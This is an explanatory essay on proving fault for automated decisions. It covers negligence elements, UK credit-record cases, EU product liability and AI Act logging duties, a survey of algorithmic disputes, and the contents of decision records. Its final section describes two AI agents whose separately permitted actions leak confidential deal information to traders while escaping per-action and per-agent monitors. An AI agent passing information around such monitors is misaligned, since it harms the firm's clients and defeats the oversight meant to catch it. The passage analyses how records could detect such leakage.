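# Establishing fault for automated decisions: records, explanations and audits

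## What must be proved before someone is at fault

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Banks use it to accept or refuse loan applications, employers to sort job applicants, and hospitals to read scans. Many of these systems rely on machine learning, in which the software derives a formula from past examples, such as the repayment histories of earlier borrowers, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A person who loses money or is hurt when a decision goes wrong (the claimant) may sue for compensation. The court will usually ask whether a person or organisation was at fault, meaning that they failed to take the care the law requires. Records of the decision, explanations of it and audits of the system can all be evidence on that question. How useful they are depends on what the claimant has to prove.

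The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, pointed out in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality. A claimant therefore has to find a human being, a company or a public authority to sue instead of the software.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the part of civil law that deals with harm done by carelessness, and it can apply between people who have no contract with each other. The claimant usually has to prove four things: that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonable person in the same position would have done, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Carelessness alone is not enough. *20.3 Negligence Torts*, a textbook chapter from VCU Libraries, explains that if a house painter's bucket falls on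 the painter's own car, the homeowner has no claim because the homeowner has lost nothing.

Some lawyers count five elements because they split causation into factual and legal causation, as the law pages of the UBC Wiki note. Factual causation usually means but-for causation, where the harm would not have happened without the breach. Legal causation concerns how far responsibility should extend, and in English law it depends largely on whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result of what the defendant did.

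The claimant has the burden of proof, so the claim fails unless the evidence proves every element. The standard of proof in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, or "more likely than not" (American lawyers say "preponderance of the evidence"). A judge who thinks it 51% likely that the breach caused the loss treats causation as proved, but at 49% the claim fails. Some laws ease the burden with a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it.

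AI has not changed this scheme in England and Wales. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a non-binding statement on unintended harms, *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, its central conclusion is that familiar doctrines, including negligence, are generally flexible enough to handle disputes about AI. Another law firm, Clyde & Co, discusses claims against hospitals and doctors in its summary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A patient who has proved a breach must still prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it caused the harm.

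Two British cases about credit records, neither involving machine learning, show how much each element can matter. In December 1998 a Mr Durkin bought a laptop in Aberdeen with a loan from HFC Bank and took it back the next morning because it lacked the internal modem he had asked for. The shop refused the return. Durkin told HFC that he had cancelled both the purchase and the loan. The bank made no enquiries before telling two credit reference agencies, which keep files on people's borrowing, that he had defaulted. The entries stayed on his file until about 2005 or 2006. He sued the bank for £250,000.

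HFC conceded that it owed Durkin a duty to take reasonable care not to make untrue statements about him to the credit reference agencies. It argued that he had not shown what enquiries it should have made or what they would have revealed, and a Scottish appeal court agreed. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *Durkin v DSG Retail Limited and another* (2014). It reasoned that if the bank had enquired, the shop would probably have disputed the return, and HFC would still not have known who was right. In that position, HFC should have held back from reporting a default, so the court found that it had breached its duty.

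Durkin did much worse on causation. The trial judge had awarded him £8,000 for the injury to his credit, £6,880 for extra interest, and £101,794 for the profit he had missed on a house in Spain. He ended up with only the £8,000. The Scottish appeal court had found no evidence of how far he would have used interest-free credit cards, or that the lack of them, rather than his general level of spending, had made him borrow against his home and left him short of a deposit for the Spanish house. The Supreme Court had no power to reopen those findings of fact. Although Durkin had proved that the bank's carelessness did him some harm, he recovered only about 3% of what he had claimed.

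The Court of Appeal rejected Smeaton's claim against Equifax, a credit reference agency, because Equifax owed him no duty of care at common law, the law that judges have built up case by case. From May 2002 to July 2006, Equifax's file showed him as subject to a bankruptcy order, although the order had ceased to stand in 2002. In the summer of 2006, NatWest consulted the file and refused his company a loan and a business account, according to the trial judgment, *Smeaton v Equifax Plc*, on the National Archives site. The trial judge found for Smeaton, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2013, as the barristers' blog Panopticon reported in *Court of Appeal gives judgment on credit reference agencies* (2013). The appeal judges also called the finding that the wrong entry had caused the loan refusal "seriously aberrant", because the only reliable evidence contradicted it. Smeaton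 also claimed under the data protection statute of the time, but an inaccurate entry did not automatically breach that statute. If the agency had correctly copied what others told it, the court had to ask whether it had taken reasonable steps to check.

Equifax was therefore not liable, even though its entry was false, a bank had read it and the loan was refused. The two judgments are compatible because HFC made its own false report about a customer, while Equifax passed on public information about a stranger. Neither judgment settles whether a lender owes a duty of care to an applicant it turns down.

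### Liability without fault

A negligence claim can fail even when nobody doubts that a machine caused the harm. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that its makers tested rigorously against every applicable standard. It injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The makers would have a weak argument that the injury was unforeseeable, because the law does not require them to have foreseen the exact mechanism. It is enough that they could have foreseen that a machine moving around a home might hurt a child somehow, even if the chance was very small. Their better defence is that they took all reasonable precautions. If they did, they breached no duty, and the family cannot recover anything from them in negligence.

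Strict liability closes that gap for some kinds of harm by making the defendant pay without proof of fault, however careful it was. EU lawmakers justify it for products as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly, in a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Their new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and covers only products first supplied or first used in the EU after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

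Under Article 10 of the directive, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though courts can presume some of these in certain circumstances. The maker can avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The directive also covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A refused loan or a rejected job application is none of these. The directive can cover a crash caused by faulty driving software, but it will not cover most of the decisions that banks and employers automate. For those, the claimant has to show fault or rely on another branch of law. Britain's strict liability for products is narrower still for AI. The Taskforce thinks it is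 unlikely to cover software supplied on its own, as Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*.

Discrimination law and administrative law also often apply to automated decisions. A decision can breach discrimination law if it treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, or if it applies an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Under administrative law, which governs public authorities, a decision can be unlawful if the authority lacked the power to make it, followed an unfair procedure, ignored relevant considerations, took irrelevant ones into account, or reached an unreasonable result.

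### Who controls which part of the decision

To allege fault, a claimant has to say who did what, and an automated decision usually involves more than one party. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the main European statute on these systems, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its professional activity. A bank that buys scoring software is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both. A deployer that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, according to the text of Article 25 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. High-risk systems fall into categories that carry the Act's heavier duties, such as hiring and credit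 scoring.

These roles determine who must do what under the Act, but not who owed a duty of care to the person harmed. Ulgen, in *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, distinguishes historic responsibility, which looks back to find who must answer for a harm, from prospective responsibility, which sets duties in advance to prevent harm. A negligence claim concerns historic responsibility, while most of the AI Act concerns prospective responsibility. An organisation can therefore have duties under the Act without being answerable for a particular loss.

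There can be many possible defendants. The Law Commission lists separate steps for preparing data, training a model, adapting it to a task, building the surrounding software, testing, release and monitoring, and a different company may carry out each one. It considers the duties each company owes unclear at present. In its example of a diagnostic system, the hospital can stop using the tool but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data may have influenced the system considerably, even though it is far removed from the patient.

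For a single decision a simpler division will do.

| Part of the decision | What it contributes | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The facts about this person, such as income and debt | The applicant or an outside data supplier; the deployer chooses the source |
| Model | The calculation that turns those facts into a score or prediction | The provider, which also chooses the data used in training |
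| Threshold | The score at which the decision changes, for example from refusal to approval | The deployer, often starting from the provider's advice |
| Business rules | Fixed instructions that apply whatever the score, such as refusing anyone under 18 | The deployer |
| Human reviewer | A person who confirms, changes or overrides the result | The deployer, as employer |

Control varies from case to case. Some providers run the whole service, including the threshold, and some lenders retrain a purchased model on their own customers' data. The contract and the system's settings show who actually had control.

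### An invented loan refusal

The following case is invented, and its model is far simpler than any that a bank would use. A lender buys a scoring model from a provider. For each applicant the model calculates

score = 0.60 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt

with income and debt both in tens of thousands of dollars. A higher score is better, and the lender approves applicants who reach the threshold. The provider recommended a threshold of 0.70. The lender set it at 0.80.

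An applicant earns $50,000 a year and has $10,000 of debt, but an outside data supplier tells the lender that the debt is $30,000. Using the reported debt, the model calculates 0.60 + 0.05 × 5 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.73, and the lender refuses the loan.

Four parties are involved: the applicant, the data supplier, the provider of the model, and the lender as its deployer.

### Logs, documentation, explanations and audits

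If the applicant sues, the lawyers may ask for several kinds of material that people outside the field tend to run together.

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a running system. For the invented refusal, it might hold the time, the two input figures, the model version, the score of 0.73 and the outcome. *Article 12* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of keeping such logs throughout their lifetime. For credit scoring, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027. Present-day logs mostly record what the software did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on systems that people and software operate together, argues that these logs capture too little of how staff carried out their oversight.

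Technical documentation describes the system in general and contains nothing about individual applicants. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, the provider of a high-risk system must write it before putting the system on the market and then keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and how the system interacts with other software. Smaller companies may supply the information on a simplified form. Providers write the documentation for regulators and the bodies that check compliance, not for claimants. In the loan example, the formula would belong in the technical documentation, but the advice to use 0.70 might instead be in the instructions for use, where the provider explains to deployers how to use the system properly.

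An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output. It can be as simple as a letter telling an applicant that their reported debt was too high for their income. It can also be a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards by analysing or probing the model. Explanations differ from log entries, which record facts such as a score of 0.73. The reason given in an explanation may be incomplete or wrong even when every log entry is correct.

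An audit is a systematic examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria. The auditor might test whether the model predicts repayment as well as the provider advertised, or whether the lender checks the figures it buys. The AI Act's conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, is similar. Audits typically cover many decisions, so an auditor can find a scoring system sound across 100,000 applicants without examining the file of an applicant who later sues.

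## Whether fault really depends on records and explanations

Records and explanations might be merely helpful in proving fault, or they might be indispensable. People who think them indispensable reason roughly as follows:

1. To show that someone was at fault for a harm, a claimant must prove a breach of duty and must prove that the breach caused the harm.
2. If a machine-learning system made the decision, proving those things requires knowing what the system did and why.
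3. Only records and explanations supply that knowledge.
4. So without records and explanations, nobody can prove fault.

A claimant may need only records or only an explanation, but the argument doesn't separate the two. Claimants need records to find out what the system did and an explanation to find out why. In the invented loan refusal, an applicant who owes $10,000 can spot the mistake from a log entry showing a debt of $30,000, without any explanation of the model. A letter saying that the applicant's debt was too high for their income would accurately explain the refusal, but could leave them unaware that the debt figure was wrong.

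Proving causation may not require an explanation either. Someone with the recorded inputs and a working copy of the model can often apply the but-for test by correcting the inputs and running the model again, without understanding how it works internally. Whether the result is itself an explanation depends on how broadly one uses the word.

### The case for explanations

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, use it broadly. They wrote for a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. By an explanation they mean a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should help to answer at least one of these questions:

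- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would a change in some factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases come out the same?

Asking whether a changed factor would have changed the decision is very close to the but-for test. The group thinks engineers can usually answer such questions without examining the system's inner workings, just as courts get reasons from people without examining their neurons. Someone who suspects that race affected a loan decision can resubmit the application with only the race changed. This doesn't reveal the lender's trade secrets, and if the outcome changes, the lender has a case to answer.

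That test can miss discrimination when the system never receives race as an input but infers it from other data, such as shopping habits. To address this, Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose collecting the sensitive information and using it only to check the system.

In their account, people owe an explanation for a decision only when it affected someone else, there is some use in knowing whether it was mistaken (typically because the injured person could get compensation), and there is reason to suspect a mistake. For now, they would hold AI systems to the standard the law already sets for people, because they fear a stricter rule would push companies towards systems that are easy to explain but make worse decisions.

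They also note that a doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still supply some when the patient sues, whereas a computer system keeps no information about a decision unless its designers arranged for it to. They therefore recommend storing the data from each decision so that someone can reconstruct and probe it later. Even then, nobody can work out how a system treated older applicants if nobody recorded applicants' ages. Explanations made after the event therefore depend on records, though records can be useful on their own.

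In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, makes the stronger claim that a fair trial over harm from AI requires explanations produced after the harm. The article separates evidence about the standards people followed when they built a system from evidence about how the system reached the harmful output. It criticises two EU proposals: the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission later withdrew, and a draft of the new Product Liability Directive. Grozdanovski argues that both steer the parties towards disputing whether the defendant complied with rules such as those in the AI Act.

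Evidence about whether a provider complied with the rules can fail to show what caused the harm. A system may rate applicants from ethnic minorities as worse risks because it learned an association between certain facts about people and the outcome it was predicting, not because its provider kept poor records. Likewise, a person hurt by a self-driving car needs to know why it turned right instead of left, and five years of statistics about that model of car will not explain that.

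Grozdanovski extends the point to defendants. Under the principle of equality of arms, both sides must have a comparable chance to present their case. An employer that bought recruitment software may understand its bias no better than the applicants do, and without an explanation it may be unable to show that the bias came from somewhere else.

These are good reasons for courts to want explanations, but they do not show that courts always need one. Grozdanovski concedes that explanation methods do not reproduce a complex model's behaviour perfectly, and most of the cases in the article concern criminal justice or public authorities, not negligence claims. One even suggests that a court can decide causation without an explanation. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from a proprietary program, COMPAS, and Loomis could not find out how it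 weighed the facts about him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. Although nobody had explained the score, the court concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the judge would have imposed the same sentence but for the score.

### Four objections

Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that under strict liability, the defendant's reasons for acting are irrelevant to whether it is liable. This doesn't undermine the argument, which is about fault, but it makes the argument less important. Legislators could use strict liability to compensate more people without deciding how much anyone must explain, although under a law like the EU's Product Liability Directive, claimants would usually still have to prove a defect.

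A second challenge relies on statistics. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup in 2023. The agency looked at results across many applicants and found that the hiring software was systematically filtering out older ones. It did not need to know why the software had rejected any particular applicant. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, such statistics can oblige the decision-maker to give an innocent explanation in American disputes about employment, housing or jury selection.

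The statistics come from records, though, so the objection counts only against the need for explanations. It is also strongest in discrimination law, where the claimant need not prove carelessness. In a negligence claim over one decision, statistics may prove that a fault harmed some people without showing which ones. Suppose a faulty data feed raises refusals among similar loan applicants from 20 in 100 to 30 in 100, and helps nobody. Ten of the 30 people refused lost a loan because of the fault, but each has only a one-in-three chance of being among those ten, and the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%. If refusals had risen to 50 in 100, the chance would be 30 in 50, or 60%, and the figures alone might persuade a court. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are therefore a little too strict when they write that statistical evidence cannot assign blame for a particular decision.

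Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people are opaque too, since they often mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher's remark that a well-groomed young applicant stands a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one, a reason lenders are unlikely to put in a letter. The reasons people do give can still be good enough for practical purposes. A woman who says she is staying at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house has explained herself without describing her brain. On this view, regulators who insist on seeing the inner workings of an AI system demand something that no judge or loan officer can provide, and may keep more accurate systems out of medicine, law and finance.

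Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs and rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. This version is somewhat blunter than the original argument by Zerilli and colleagues, who support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions but object to the kind of explanation that regulators ask for. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard and describes two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher standard.

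Much of this dispute matters less for proving fault than it seems to. Courts have long found people careless without knowing what they were thinking. The UK Supreme Court considered what HFC Bank knew and did when it decided that the bank had breached its duty to Durkin. But as Stewart notes, lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker and can't get testimony from an algorithm. So there is a fair case for demanding fuller records of automated decisions than of human ones, even if one agrees with Zerilli and colleagues about inner workings.

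With good records, automated decisions may be easier to investigate than human ones. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that, with suitable requirements, investigators could examine an entire algorithmic decision process and find out far more easily whether discrimination had occurred. An investigator might ask a loan officer to reconsider a woman's application as though it came from a man, but the officer will remember the earlier decision and probably guess the purpose of the exercise. A saved model will process the altered application exactly as it would any other. Without such requirements, the lender might delete the model and the inputs, in which case an investigator may learn more from the loan officer.

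The last objection is that an organisation can be careless in adopting a system, and a claimant can prove this without explaining any single output. Grozdanovski describes an Arkansas programme that paid for home care for people with serious disabilities and low incomes. Nurses had used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into 23 tiers based on the answers to a 286-question assessment, and nurses could not move anyone to another tier. Some people went without food or stayed in soiled clothes. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the claimants' favour. Grozdanovski attributes the fault to the decision to make reliance on the algorithm compulsory. However, the order was only temporary and the claimants relied on a statute about administrative procedure rather than on negligence, so the case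 is not quite a finding of fault.

*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) shows more clearly that this sort of proof can establish a breach of duty without establishing what difference the breach made. Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, complained that the prison service had assessed him with psychological and actuarial tools developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. The service had long known of this concern but had not checked whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada held that it had breached its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep accurate information about offenders. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because he had no evidence that the tools actually overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

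The loan example would have the same gap. A lender that buys debt figures and never checks them may well be careless, and its contracts and emails could prove it. The applicant would still have to show that the carelessness caused the refusal. That means establishing which figure the model received and whether the correct figure would have changed the result.

The original argument is therefore too strong. Claimants can often prove a breach without an explanation of the system's output, but they will find it much harder to prove that the breach caused a particular refusal if nobody kept a record of that refusal. An explanation is one way to establish the cause from the record, but rerunning the model may work just as well.

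### Stewart's survey of 168 disputes

To study this question, Stewart, an independent researcher, examined 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. The disputes cover employment, housing, credit, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Stewart found them in legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups' lists, and recorded how much evidence the people challenging each decision were able to get.

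Full access meant the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant the outputs or patterns in aggregate data. A dispute counted as a success if it ended in a judgment for the challengers, a court order, a formal regulatory finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
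| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved disputes with some access (93%) and in 1 of the 11 without it (9%). The one success without access was in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators led the state to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

Stewart also rated the explanations that organisations had given. Challengers with access to evidence won between 92% and 94% of the time, whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing. In four disputes, challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and they lost all four. This fits the idea that evidence matters more than explanations, but four disputes is a very small sample.

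Stewart states that these findings do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down clients whose cases they cannot prove, which keeps many hopeless disputes out of the sample. Claimants who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong tend to drop the matter. Judges may also order disclosure because a case is strong, and the case may then succeed for that reason rather than because of access. Challengers' resources are a further complication, since government agencies, which are well resourced, had access in all 34 of their resolved cases.

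The sample appears to be strongly selected. Excluding six disputes about online platforms, challengers with full access won all 45 resolved cases. If the sample represented disputes in general, at least a few people would have obtained all the evidence and found that the decision against them was correct.

The coding is another reason for doubt. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47. That shows consistency, but a second person might have read the cases differently. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could state a specific, testable claim (for example, that a system penalised applicants over 50) and no access if they could only allege bias in general. This rule builds some of the result into the measurement, because challengers who can say exactly what went wrong already have a stronger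 case.

The data are also plainly inconsistent. The main results include 11 resolved cases without access, other tables have 13, and the full case list has 14. Stewart's text describes three cases as failing despite access, including a housing claim against the property company Redfin, but the list shows no access in any of them. These errors are too small to close the gap between 93% and 9%, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

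Some challengers without access failed for reasons other than lack of evidence. Three of those failures on the case list involved Uber or Lyft and ended because of arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Two more were complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, which took no action. Some successes also did not involve proof of fault. For example, Stewart counts Amazon's decision to scrap an internal hiring tool after an audit as a success.

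The six platform disputes, among them *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*, all failed even though Stewart coded them as having full access. The explanation offered is Section 230, an American statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The full-access label is questionable, since courts often decide whether Section 230 applies from the complaint alone, before the platform has to hand over any evidence. The six cases still illustrate that a claim can fail because the defendant has legal immunity, however good the evidence might be.

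### A right to query the system

Stewart's remedy is a legal right, called counterfactual interrogation, to test the system. Anyone whom an algorithm had turned down for a job, a home or credit could ask for access within 30 days, without suing. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application, choosing which details to change. They would see the score, confidence interval and percentile rank for each version, but not the model's internals. Organisations already sometimes tell people what change would have led to a different decision, but the organisation chooses which change to mention.

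Stewart gives the example of an invented engineer, Maria, aged 58, whose application scores 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. She could appeal on that basis, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Replacing the older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises the score to 0.69, which the employer could defend more easily because the newer technologies require different skills. Stewart would let an adjudicator decide which changes should not affect the score.

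Such a test would be useful evidence that age had affected the score. In a negligence claim, Maria would still have to prove that the employer had been careless and that she would otherwise have got the job. The right also depends on records, since the employer must still have the version of the model that rejected her. If it had discarded that version, Stewart would apply a presumption in her favour. A dishonest company might build a test interface that behaved better than its live system, much as some carmakers cheated in emissions tests. The proposal therefore includes unannounced checks by regulators.

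## What to record when the decision is made

The model and other evidence can disappear after an automated decision. The data supplier may correct its file, the lender may change its threshold, and the member of staff who looked at the case may forget it. To show later what happened, an organisation has to keep a decision record, which contains everything about one decision: the inputs, the software versions and settings, the output, and what people did.

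### The contents of a decision record

For the invented loan refusal, a usable record would look something like this.

| Field | Entry in the loan example | Question about fault that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | Income $50,000, debt $30,000 | Did the model work from wrong facts? |
| Source of each value, and any checks | Debt from an outside supplier, with the date; no check | Did the supplier or the lender introduce the error, and did the lender try to catch it? |
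| Model version | The provider's version number, with a saved copy | Which formula produced the score? |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | None, because the model is a formula | Did the instructions, the documents or the model cause the mistake? |
| Threshold, and who set it | 0.80, with the manager's name, the date and the reason | Who chose to be stricter than the provider advised, and why? |
| Later rules | Each rule the software applied, with its result | Would the lender have refused this applicant whatever the score? |
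| Output | Score 0.73, refusal, copy of the letter | Did the system produce the refusal, or did someone change the result afterwards? |
| Human reviewer | What was on the screen, what the reviewer did, the time available | Could the reviewer have caught the mistake? |

An input value needs a label and a unit as well as a number. The formula takes debt in tens of thousands of dollars, so a carelessly kept log might show $30,000 of debt only as "3". Someone reading it two years later has to know what the 3 means and that the figure came from an outside supplier. The note about checks matters because a wrong figure does not by itself prove carelessness, as Smeaton found when he sued Equifax.

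Model versions matter because providers keep changing their models. Suppose the provider retrains this one a month after the refusal, and the weight on debt falls from 0.04 to 0.03. The new version would give the same application 0.60 + 0.05 × 5 − 0.03 × 3 = 0.76. An expert who tested only that version would be testing a model the lender didn't use for the refusal. A version number is therefore of little use unless someone has also kept that version of the model. If the claimant alleges that the provider trained the model carelessly, the records also have to cover its training. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that someone can reconstruct how a model was developed.

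If the lender used a language model to work out applicants' debts from their bank statements, the record would also need the exact prompt, which is the text that tells the model what to do. It would need copies of the statements and of any other documents the software looked up and added to the prompt, because a link may later lead to a different version. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the record should include the settings that control this and the answer the model gave.

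The record should include the threshold, which is easy to overlook because it is the same for every applicant. A score of 0.73 passes the provider's recommended threshold but fails the lender's, so the score alone does not explain the refusal. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives a similar example from fraud detection. A payment scores 0.72, just below the 0.75 at which the system would have sent it for review, and turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator then has to ask whether the model gave it the wrong score or whether 0.75 was the wrong threshold for that kind of payment. The record should also include the reason for the threshold. A lender that had suffered heavy losses might sensibly be stricter than the provider advised, and a note made at the time is better evidence of that than a justification offered after someone sues.

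Business rules can make the score irrelevant. If the lender refused everyone who had moved in the past three months, and this applicant had just moved, the wrong debt figure would not be a but-for cause of the refusal. Solozobov points out that the model and the rules often write to separate logs, in different formats and with different retention periods, so some of the records needed to explain a decision can be deleted before the rest.

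The fields about the reviewer are probably the hardest to fill in honestly. A log may show that an employee confirmed the refusal at 10:42. If that employee handled 40 applications an hour, they had 90 seconds for each, and if the screen showed only the score, they could not have noticed a wrong debt figure. The fault might then lie with the manager who arranged the work rather than the reviewer. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* criticises companies for offering an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, and argues that the real evidence includes the reviewer's name, what the reviewer had authority to decide, and what was supposed to trigger an intervention. Even a good record is limited, because the data cannot distinguish a reviewer who thought about a case from one who treated the review as a formality, as Solozobov concedes.

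Many existing logs hold enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge it, so they help mostly to establish causation rather than breach. In the loan example, anyone with the two inputs, the model and the threshold could reproduce the refusal, but they could not tell whether the lender had reason to doubt the supplier's figure or whether it was sensible to use this model for this kind of loan.

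### What the EU AI Act requires

The record-keeping duties in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act fall well short of that list. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system's logs be able to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. All three concern supervising the system, not helping a refused applicant prove fault, although the logs may also do that.

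The Act lists minimum contents for only one kind of log. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, must be able to record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 specifies no fields for credit scoring or hiring systems. A lender could therefore log only the time and the score, and argue that the Act requires nothing more.

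*Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the technical documentation and certain other documents available to national authorities for ten years. *Article 19* (Mishcon de Reya) and *Article 26* (European Commission) separately cover how long logs must be kept, with almost identical rules for providers and deployers.

| Article | Who must keep it | What they must keep | For how long |
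|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents, declaration of conformity, and any papers from outside assessors | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Automatically generated logs under its control | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Automatically generated logs under its control | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months |

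Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so that law will set the period for many lenders. No such rule applies to employers that use hiring software.

Six months is short compared with the time people have to sue. English law, for instance, generally allows six years for a negligence claim over financial loss. A company that deleted its logs after the six-month minimum would have none left if someone sued during the remaining five and a half years. It might still have the technical documentation, but not the figure the model received about a particular applicant. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" could support a longer period, but the Act gives no method for calculating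 one.

It is also unclear who must keep the logs when a provider runs the software on its own servers and the lender sees only the results. Each party must keep only the logs "under their control", and the articles do not define control. The two companies should settle this in their contract, because otherwise each may assume that the other is keeping the logs.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the content of the four articles. Cars, aircraft and now machinery come under a separate part of Annex I, to which the four articles do not apply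 directly, so a claimant hurt in a crash has to rely on vehicle law.

The amendment also clarified an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. These systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before the duties began. If the provider in the loan example first sold its scoring model in 2026 and never significantly changed the design, a lender could buy a copy in 2029 and neither company would have to keep logs under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

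Guidance may fill some of the gaps. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), groups the events to be logged according to the purposes in Article 12. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, whereas its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk.

### When a record can establish a finding

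More logging may not help if the logs contain the wrong things. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) tries to state what a record must contain for people to use it to answer a legal question. The report, published in July, covers yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record is sufficient to answer such a question if some procedure could reliably work out the answer from the record alone.

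Janssen argues that the record must assign events to the relevant legal category, which the report calls typing. It must also include the relation on which the answer depends, such as where some data came from or whether a person's authority was still valid when they used it. For example, a log may show that a program sent a file at noon. To establish whether protected data left the company, the log must also show whether the file contained protected data and whether the recipient was outside the company.

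The main example concerns an information barrier, a set of rules that keeps confidential information in one part of a firm from reaching another part. The firm uses two AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of steps on their own. Agent A may read documents about a deal that is not yet public, and Agent B may send messages to the firm's traders. Suppose A reads the documents and B sends a message. Both actions are permitted, and the firm has breached the barrier only if information from the documents reached the message.

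Software that checks permissions one action at a time will find nothing wrong, and neither will a monitor that follows one agent at a time. An ordinary log of both agents shows a read and a send, but not whether any information passed between the agents. Adding a trail from the message back to its sources helps, although it might show only that the message drew on file 17, not that file 17 was confidential. Confidentiality labels without a trail would show that A read something confidential and that B wrote to the traders, which may be a coincidence. With both the trail and the labels, an investigator could in principle determine whether the message to the traders drew on confidential information.

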